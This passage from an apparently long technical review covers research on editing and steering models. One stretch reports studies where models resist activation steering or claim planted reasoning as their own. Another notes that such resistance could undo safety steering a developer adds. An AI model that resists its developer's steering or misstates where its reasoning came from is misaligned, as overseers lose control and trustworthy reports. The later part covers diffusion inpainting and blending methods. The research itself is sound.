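A model can also leave an error in its reasoning and correct it in the answer. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) started chains of thought with an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6. In one problem, a woman collects 16 eggs, uses 3 and then 4, and sells the rest for 2 dollars each. The model's reasoning kept the error and reached 20 dollars, but its final answer was the correct 18 dollars.

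This happened in 55 to 78 per cent of GSM8K problems for three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. These models corrected the error within their reasoning less than 6 per cent of the time, whereas Qwen3-4B did so in 43 per cent of GSM8K problems and 82 per cent of MATH-500 problems.

Phan and colleagues call this hidden self-correction and argue that the models detect the error internally. They ruled out memorised answers by repeating the test on new problems. They also hid the question to check whether the models were ignoring the reasoning and solving the problem afresh. R1-Qwen-32B still recovered on 67 per cent of GSM8K problems, compared with 74 per cent with the question visible.

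That test does not rule out the simpler explanation that the model redid the sum while writing its answer, without detecting a mistake. The corrupted reasoning still contains the numbers 3 and 4 and the instructions for using them. In the example with the hidden question, the model writes 3 + 4 = 7 in its final answer and works out the rest from there.

Their steering experiments provide better evidence for an internal signal. They computed a difference-of-means vector that points from answers after correct reasoning towards recovered answers. Adding it raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM8K after planted errors from 77 to nearly 90 per cent, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50 per cent.

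Tests that plant small errors may overstate how well models correct themselves. In Phan and colleagues' normal runs on GSM8K, the four models reached the right final answer only about 5 to 11 per cent of the time when their own reasoning went wrong. A single arithmetic error is probably easier to repair than a misunderstood question. That would also explain why Yang and colleagues saw so little recovery, since many of their insertions were whole solutions built on a wrong premise. Recovery also depends on how many steps are left ("When during a chain of thought does an intervention have the most effect?").

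### Do models notice the edit?

Perhaps models undo edits because they detect changes to their reasoning. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested this in four large open models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5. They altered half of the chains of thought and asked the models which ones had changed, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

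Models warned that their reasoning might have been changed were only modestly better than chance at detecting changes, and often the difference was not statistically significant. Most results on two of the three benchmarks were not significant even when the researchers had deleted the second half of the reasoning. Without a warning, the models did no better than chance. They detected changes to another model's reasoning about as well as changes to their own.

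When told that one step had changed and asked where, the models found a reworded or missing step only a few per cent of the time, but an irrelevant added step 42.5 to 89.5 per cent of the time. They seem to detect text that makes no sense in context, whoever wrote it.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found stronger detection in some commercial models. They tested harmless preferences, such as independent or blockbuster games, and kept only questions that a model answered the same way in seven different wordings. They then planted reasoning for the other option. Claude Opus 4.5 said the planted text was not its own in about 35 per cent of cases, and never said this of unaltered text. It moved away from the planted preference in 48.6 per cent of cases, but in about half of those it afterwards claimed the planted text as its own.

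Across models, detecting planted reasoning was almost unrelated to resisting it (r = 0.08). When another model reworded the planted reasoning, Anthropic's models detected it much more often but did not consistently resist it more. Resistance depended mainly on whether the text contradicted the model's usual preference. A model can therefore return to its normal answer without detecting the tampering, because that answer is still the most likely one.

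Detection can also depend on incidental formatting. In one set of transcripts, the testing software had added hidden tags to some messages. Claude Opus 4.5 cited these tags as evidence, and removing them substantially changed the results. When Wang and colleagues asked models to continue an altered conversation, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever remarked on the change unprompted.

Awareness of tampering is therefore unlikely to be the main reason edits fail in open models, though it may contribute in some commercial ones. It also doesn't fully explain the self-doubt in Wu and colleagues' experiments, where models mistook genuine corrections for errors. The sentence that reduced this self-doubt was in the model's own voice, but it also named the user as the source, so the content may have mattered more than the voice.

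### Resistance to steering

A steering vector is harder for a model to undo than an inserted sentence, because the vector keeps acting on every new token. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, found that Llama-3.3-70B occasionally undoes the steering. They asked the model to explain everyday and technical subjects while strengthening a sparse-autoencoder feature unrelated to the subject. In one case, they asked about probability while strengthening a feature for body positions. The model began by discussing standing, sitting and lying down, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and then gave a mostly sensible explanation of probability.

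Llama-3.3-70B restarted like this in 7.4 per cent of 4,877 steered answers, and the new attempt was better in about half of those, giving a successful recovery rate of 3.8 per cent. Four smaller models stayed below 1 per cent. The count includes only explicit restarts, so it would miss a model that drifted back to the subject without restarting. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 answers.

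The model can restart in response to irrelevant text alone, without detecting the steering. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic openings to an unsteered copy of the model, it restarted more often (7 to 13.5 per cent of the time, against 2 to 3 per cent in matched steered runs) and succeeded in about 95 per cent of its attempts. Steering apparently made the model less likely to restart and less able to recover.

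They also asked why the model stayed on topic after restarting. On a relevance scale, steered text scored 8.7 with no helpful opening and 30.4 after an on-topic passage of matched length, while text after a real restart scored 54.5. The researchers conclude that recent on-topic words account for only about half of the improvement. Some of the rest may be a selection effect, because an answer counts as a recovery only if the second attempt scored higher than the first, and the comparison runs were not filtered this way.

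Next, they searched for features that respond differently to matching and mismatched questions and answers, and found 26. Setting them to zero reduced restarts from 7.4 to 5.5 per cent of answers, and successful recoveries from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent. Removing random features with similar activity did not reduce recoveries. The 26 features therefore contribute to the behaviour, but three quarters of the restarts happened without them. Setting features to zero can create unnatural states ("Why do large or abrupt changes push a model into states it never normally enters?"), although the quality of first attempts barely changed.

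This kind of recovery could protect a model from an attacker who steers it off task. It could also weaken steering that a developer adds for safety, because the model cannot distinguish helpful steering from harmful steering. When McKenzie and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and correct itself if it went off topic, restarts rose from 7.4 to 31.7 per cent and successful recoveries to 14.8 per cent. Such an instruction may therefore work against a developer's steering. However, the experiments used only irrelevant topics, and steering towards honesty or caution may be much less likely to trigger recovery.

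## Does gradual blending work better than an abrupt change?

"Gradual" can describe how much of a state we replace, how sharp the boundary is between the changed part and the rest, or how smoothly the intervention's strength changes over the steps. An intervention can be gradual in one of these ways and abrupt in the others, so each needs separate evidence.

A gradual schedule often has a lower total dose than an abrupt one, which could also explain a better result. A *matched-dose test* avoids this problem by giving both schedules the same total. It might compare a strength that fades in and out over eight steps (0, 1, 3, 4, 4, 3, 1, 0) with an abrupt schedule (0, 0, 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0). But the faded schedule still spreads its dose over six steps instead of four, so it would do about a fifth less damage if damage is proportional to the square of the strength ("How should a limited amount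 of steering be spread over the steps?"). The cleanest test of smoothness would compare the faded schedule with the same strengths in a jumbled order, such as 0, 3, 1, 4, 1, 4, 3, 0.

### Overwriting part of an image

*Inpainting* means filling in a missing part of a picture while keeping the rest. An ordinary diffusion model can do this without further training if we overwrite the known pixels at every step. *Statistical validation of calorimeter inpainting with generative diffusion priors* (2026), which fills gaps in the readings of a particle detector, gives the procedure:

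1. The model denoises the whole picture by one step.
2. The program takes the known pixels from the original and adds fresh noise, to match the new noise level.
3. It pastes them over the model's version of the known region and keeps the model's version everywhere else.

No noise remains at the last step, so the known pixels come out exactly right, but the rest of the picture may not fit them. Suppose every picture has two pixels, either both white (+1) or both black (−1), and the two cases are equally common. We know the left pixel is white, so the right one must be white too. At a noise level of 10, both noisy pixels might happen to be −8. Given only those values, the chance of a white picture is 42 per cent, so the network predicts −0.16 for the right pixel, when the correct prediction is +1. The network's input includes a noisy copy of the left pixel but no indication that we are certain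 of its true value.

Janati, Durmus and colleagues (2025) explain in *Bridging Diffusion Posterior Sampling and Monte Carlo methods* that correct sampling would need an extra term at every step. The term depends on how likely the current noisy picture is to end up with the right known pixels. We can calculate this likelihood directly when there are only two possible pictures, but for real images it is an average over everything the model might still produce, which nobody can compute exactly.

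*RePaint* (2022) reports that plain overwriting typically produces a filled-in region that matches the texture around it but makes no sense as part of the picture. The program adds noise to the known pixels without regard to what the model has generated, and each later step can change the image less, so the process ends before the two regions are consistent. *RePaint* therefore adds one step's worth of noise back to the combined picture, then denoises and overwrites again, several times at each noise level. In the two-pixel example, the left pixel would get a new noisy value each time, and these values would average to white. *MGE-LDM* (2025), which uses the method for music, gives a similar explanation.

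This repetition raised the number of steps from 200 to 961 in *Score-based diffusion models for accurate crystal-structure inpainting and reconstruction of hydrogen positions* (2026). Using the extra steps to denoise more gradually, with a smaller change at each step, still fails to harmonise the regions, according to *RePaint*. The model needs to adjust the generated region to the known one repeatedly while the noise is still high enough for large changes.

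### Replacing only part of a state

Adding some noise to a finished picture and regenerating it replaces only part of its content. *PixelRush* (Lai, Nguyen and Tran, 2026) uses this method to add fine detail to enlarged pictures. With an ordinary 50-step model, going all the way to full noise and back gave an FID of 54.70 and took 67 seconds. Going only part of the way took 15 steps and 18 seconds, and improved the FID to 52.90. Replacing less of the content was fine here because the small picture already had a good layout, and replacing that could only do harm.

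Another way to replace part of a state is to average it with something else. In *FreeBlend*, Zhou, Shen and Wang (2025) combine two concepts, such as a car and a cat, by averaging the developing image with noisy pictures of each. They compared three rules for the share that comes from those pictures:

| Share from the reference pictures | Blending score | Image quality |
|---|---|---|
| Falls over time | 9.16 | 0.524 |
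| Stays constant | 7.89 | 0.486 |
| Rises over time | 8.54 | 0.498 |

The blending score measures how closely the result resembles both concepts. The rule that replaced a smaller share as the run went on scored best, which suggests that a large replacement is safer early than late. But the blending scores had standard deviations of about 3, and the three rules did not replace the same total amount.

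Averaging noisy pictures can also leave too little noise, a risk that overwriting avoids. If two pictures have independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, an equal mixture has noise with a standard deviation of only 0.71. The network is trained for a value of 1 at that step, so the mixture differs from its usual input. This mismatch may be one reason why, as the researchers warn, a constant mixing ratio can blur the image.

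### Soft and sharp boundaries

*Differential Diffusion* (Levin and Fried, 2023) is an early method for soft boundaries in which the user gives every pixel a strength between 0 and 1. The program overwrites each pixel with a noisy copy of the original for part of the run, then leaves it free. In a run of 100 steps, it overwrites a pixel of strength 0.3 for the first 70 steps and leaves it free for the last 30. A soft edge is therefore made up of many abrupt switches at different times. At any one step, each pixel is either fully overwritten or free, so its noise is always at the right level.

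For inpainting, Levin and Fried blur the edge of the mask that marks the region to be filled, then use the blurred mask as the map of strengths. In their example pictures, a sharp edge made the preserved part look pasted on. Blending the original with a finished inpainting also left visible artefacts, even with a blurred mask. Applying the soft edge during generation, while the model could still adapt both sides, gave a more natural transition.

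Blurring a mask moves strength from one side of the edge to the other and keeps the total the same, unless the blur runs off the picture, so the soft edge did not work better because the intervention was weaker overall. A second test points the same way. When the program copied each pixel from the original only once, just before releasing it, the pictures were blurrier and had sharper transitions than when it overwrote the pixels repeatedly. Repeated overwriting probably worked better because the network had the surroundings as input from the start. Both comparisons rest on a few example pictures, though, which may make the methods look better than they are.

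*PixelRush* compares abrupt and gradual blending numerically. To make very large pictures, the program splits the image into overlapping patches, denoises each one and joins them. The usual method gives both patches equal weight throughout the overlap, so a patch's weight drops abruptly from 1 to ½ at one edge of the overlap and from ½ to 0 at the other. Lai and colleagues replaced these jumps with a smooth slope. Each patch's weight still averages ½ across the overlap, so its total contribution is the same under both methods.

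With a single denoising step, the slope improved FID from 57.23 to 56.16. Mixing random noise into the model's prediction then restored fine detail and improved FID by another six points. Equal weights work well enough when the model has many steps, presumably because later steps repair the seams, so soft boundaries should matter most when few steps remain.

The amount of added noise also matters. The noise helped when the program used it once, but it spoiled the picture in a method with many steps. Lai and colleagues attribute this to a build-up of errors.

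### Switching, alternating and mixing prompts

Suppose we want an image that is part lion and part cat. We could start with the prompt "lion" and switch to "cat" halfway, or alternate between the two at every step. We could also average the two *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent the prompts, and use that average throughout. Averaging is the smoothest of these methods, and alternating is the most abrupt.

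Olearo, Longari and colleagues (2025) compared these methods in *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, using Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older model, with 25 steps. They also tried a split method, which gives one prompt to the first part of the network and the other prompt to the rest. Each method gave the two prompts equal shares, or as near as possible, so this is close to a matched-dose test. One hundred young adults ranked the results for 22 pairs of prompts. The table shows the average ranks, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

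| Pairs | Switch | Alternate | Split | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar things | 2.23 | 2.54 | 2.99 | 2.24 |
| Different things | 2.27 | 2.35 | 2.62 | 2.76 |
| Compound words | 2.36 | 2.48 | 2.38 | 2.79 |
| Portrait and painting | 2.52 | 1.82 | 2.43 | 3.23 |
| Landmarks | 2.20 | 2.38 | 2.52 | 2.90 |
| All | 2.32 | 2.33 | 2.60 | 2.75 |

Switching and alternating tied overall. In direct comparisons, participants preferred each of them to mixing about 60 per cent of the time. Mixing did well only for similar things, and much of that success came from one pair, a rabbit and a lion. For a rocket and a carrot, switching had an average rank of 1.77 and mixing 3.44.

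Mixing can fail because the midpoint between two embeddings may not mean anything. For example, a mixture of "car" and "lego bricks" gave an almost ordinary car. Alternating avoids this because the network only receives real prompts. If the steps are small, two alternating steps move the image about as far as two steps along the average of the two predictions. Alternating therefore blends the network's outputs rather than its inputs, which can give a very different picture from mixing.

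Switching is sensitive to timing. After a late switch, the layout is already fixed and the model cannot turn it into the second concept. The model often removed fine detail instead, leaving flat colours and simplified shapes, which Olearo and colleagues saw in none of the other methods. This could happen even with a switch at the halfway point, as with "kung fu" and "panda". If the switch comes too early, little of the first concept survives.

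The rankings reflect each method at its best, because the researchers picked the most appealing of ten images for each method and pair. That probably helped alternating, which they said sometimes produced no blend and occasionally a very good one.

### Moving a hidden state part of the way

For hidden states, the counterpart of partial replacement is *transport*. A function T maps ordinary states to states typical of the target behaviour, and the program moves each state a fraction k of the way:

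h′ = (1 − k) · h + k · T(h), with k between 0 and 1

Suppose that one feature has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in ordinary text, and an average of 8 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in polite text. A simple map between them is T(h) = 8 + 0.5 × (h − 2). The ordinary way to steer is to add a multiple of 6, the difference between the averages. For a state at 4, the two methods give:

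| Dose | Adding | Transport |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 6.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 9 |
| 5 | 34 | not allowed |

Transport cannot overshoot T(h), while an added vector can push the state as far as we like. Most of this protection comes from the limit on k, and we could also limit the added vector to a dose of 1. The map itself provides the right spread. The state at 4 is two standard deviations above the ordinary average, and transport puts it two standard deviations above the polite average, while adding the full difference puts it four above the polite average.

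Moving only halfway is not necessarily safer. At k = 0.5, a typical state lands at 5, which is three standard deviations above the ordinary average and six below the polite one. Hardly any natural states lie there, so in this example the full dose gives a more normal result than half of it. (The midpoint can also be unnatural in ways that one feature does not show; see "Why do large or abrupt changes push a model into states it never normally enters?") The limit also applies only to a single use of the map. If the program applied the same map again at a later layer, the state at 9 would move to 11.5.

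Linear AcT uses a learned map of this kind, yet plain addition did better when Macocco and colleagues steered base models towards a concept.

### Letting the model's state set the strength

A program can also set the strength at each point according to how far the state is from the target. In-Distribution Steering does this while keeping each state within the normal range for the behaviour, and it beat a fixed strength overall. Vogels and colleagues also report the average strength for one model, Gemma-2-2B, which was 0.08 on every task for the fixed method. The last three columns show the share of answers each method corrected.

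| Task | Average adaptive strength | Adaptive | Fixed | Fixed, 1.5 times as strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.12 | 92% | 93% | 69% |
| Hallucination | 0.21 | 33% | 27% | 24% |
| Short-sightedness | 0.33 | 22% | 2% | 22% |

The adaptive method steered 1.5 to 4 times as strongly as the fixed method, so lighter steering does not explain its advantage, which was largest where it steered most strongly. It had no advantage on refusal, where the two methods were closest in strength. The fixed method corrected more refusal answers in three of the six models and had lower perplexity in all six.

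The results still support adapting the strength. Raising the fixed strength by 50% helped on short-sightedness but hurt on refusal, so neither fixed setting suited both tasks. The adaptive method came close to the best result on each task without separate tuning.

However, adapting the strength to the model's state doesn't guarantee safety, and the rule for choosing the strength matters more than whether it varies. MERA, the method that made Gemma repeat "here", also calculates a new strength for every token. When tested on refusal, it did worse than the fixed strength in all six models, and in two of them no answer showed the desired behaviour afterwards.

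In *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026) set the steering strength according to the model's uncertainty. At the start of each paragraph of reasoning, the program measures the entropy of the next token. It does not steer if the entropy is below the 80th percentile of values recorded in advance. Above that threshold, it chooses a strength between 0.5 and 1, with higher entropy giving a higher strength, and keeps that strength until the paragraph ends. The program picks the steering vector from a prepared collection by matching the current state to similar earlier ones.

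On six sets of maths problems, the share of problems solved at least once in four attempts rose from 75.2 to 81.9 per cent for Qwen3-8B and from 78.6 to 84.4 per cent for Qwen3-14B. The best competing method reached 79.0 and 81.3 per cent, respectively. None of the competing methods used a steering vector of fixed strength, so these figures do not show that varying the strength helps.

The researchers also removed one part of the method at a time. Accuracy fell when they removed the scaling, but it fell most, by up to 5 per cent in relative terms, when they stopped matching the vector to the state. The choice of direction therefore mattered more than the choice of strength. Accuracy also fell when they removed the rule that switches steering off below the 80th percentile. That rule is abrupt, because the strength jumps from 0 to 0.5. If the entropies are distributed as in the calibration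 data, the scaled version has an average strength of about 0.75, so a fair test of the scaling would compare it with a constant strength of 0.75.

Control theory offers a more general way to adapt the strength. Nguyen, Vu and Nguyen (2025) argue in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* that common steering methods amount to proportional control, in which the push is proportional to the current error, meaning the state's distance from its target. Under such a controller, the state can settle short of the target. For example, if the text pulls the state back by 1 unit at every step and the push is half the error, the two balance when the error is 2, and the state gets no closer.

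Nguyen and colleagues' method, PID Steering, adds an integral term and a derivative term. The integral term grows with the sum of past errors, so the push keeps increasing until the error is gone. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing and can reduce overshooting. They report that PID Steering consistently beats existing methods across several families of models.

Here, too, a better score may come from more steering. An integral term keeps increasing the steering strength for as long as the error lasts. If the steering direction cannot produce the behaviour, the strength will keep growing to no benefit unless the program caps it. A comparison with a fixed strength should therefore report the average strength the controller used, as Vogels and colleagues did for Gemma.

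### Smooth and abrupt schedules

There is little evidence that a schedule should rise and fall smoothly. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tested image guidance and found no benefit from fading it in and out rather than switching it on and off. Zhu and Zhu found no consistent benefit from fading steering out rather than applying it only to a short prefix. Rojas and colleagues reported the main result in favour of smoothness, but they did not match the total dose between schedules.

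The theory of schedules gives no reason to expect gradual blending to work better, because it assumes that the damage at each step depends only on the strength at that step. Under that assumption, a jump between neighbouring steps does no extra damage. Blending would help only if the jump itself made the output worse. The prompt experiments suggest that jumps often do little harm in image models, since the alternating method changed the prompt at every step and still tied for first place.

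Varying the strength can still help if the strength follows the growth of the relevant features, as in *Steering Without Breaking*, but the schedule need not be smooth.

### When small moves do not add up

Gradual blending can also fail because the model undoes each small push before the next one. In the earlier example with clusters at −10 and +10, a sample's cluster is already settled once the noise has fallen to 3. If we then try to move a sample from −10 to +10 in five pushes of 4 units, the first push takes it to −6, where its chance of ending near +10 is only 0.0006 per cent. Given enough time between pushes, the model pulls the sample back towards −10, and the second push starts from almost the same place as the first. A single push of 20 units would have worked, though with serious drawbacks.

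Something similar may happen in *FreeBlend*, where extending the blending too far into the run produced overlapping objects instead of a single new one. By then each object has its own outline, and adding small amounts of the other concept cannot merge them.

Small pushes work much better while the outcome is still undecided. At a noise level of 10, in the middle of the critical window, the same push from −10 to −6 raises the chance of ending near +10 from 12 to 23 per cent. The model then pulls the sample back less strongly, so the next push can build on the first.
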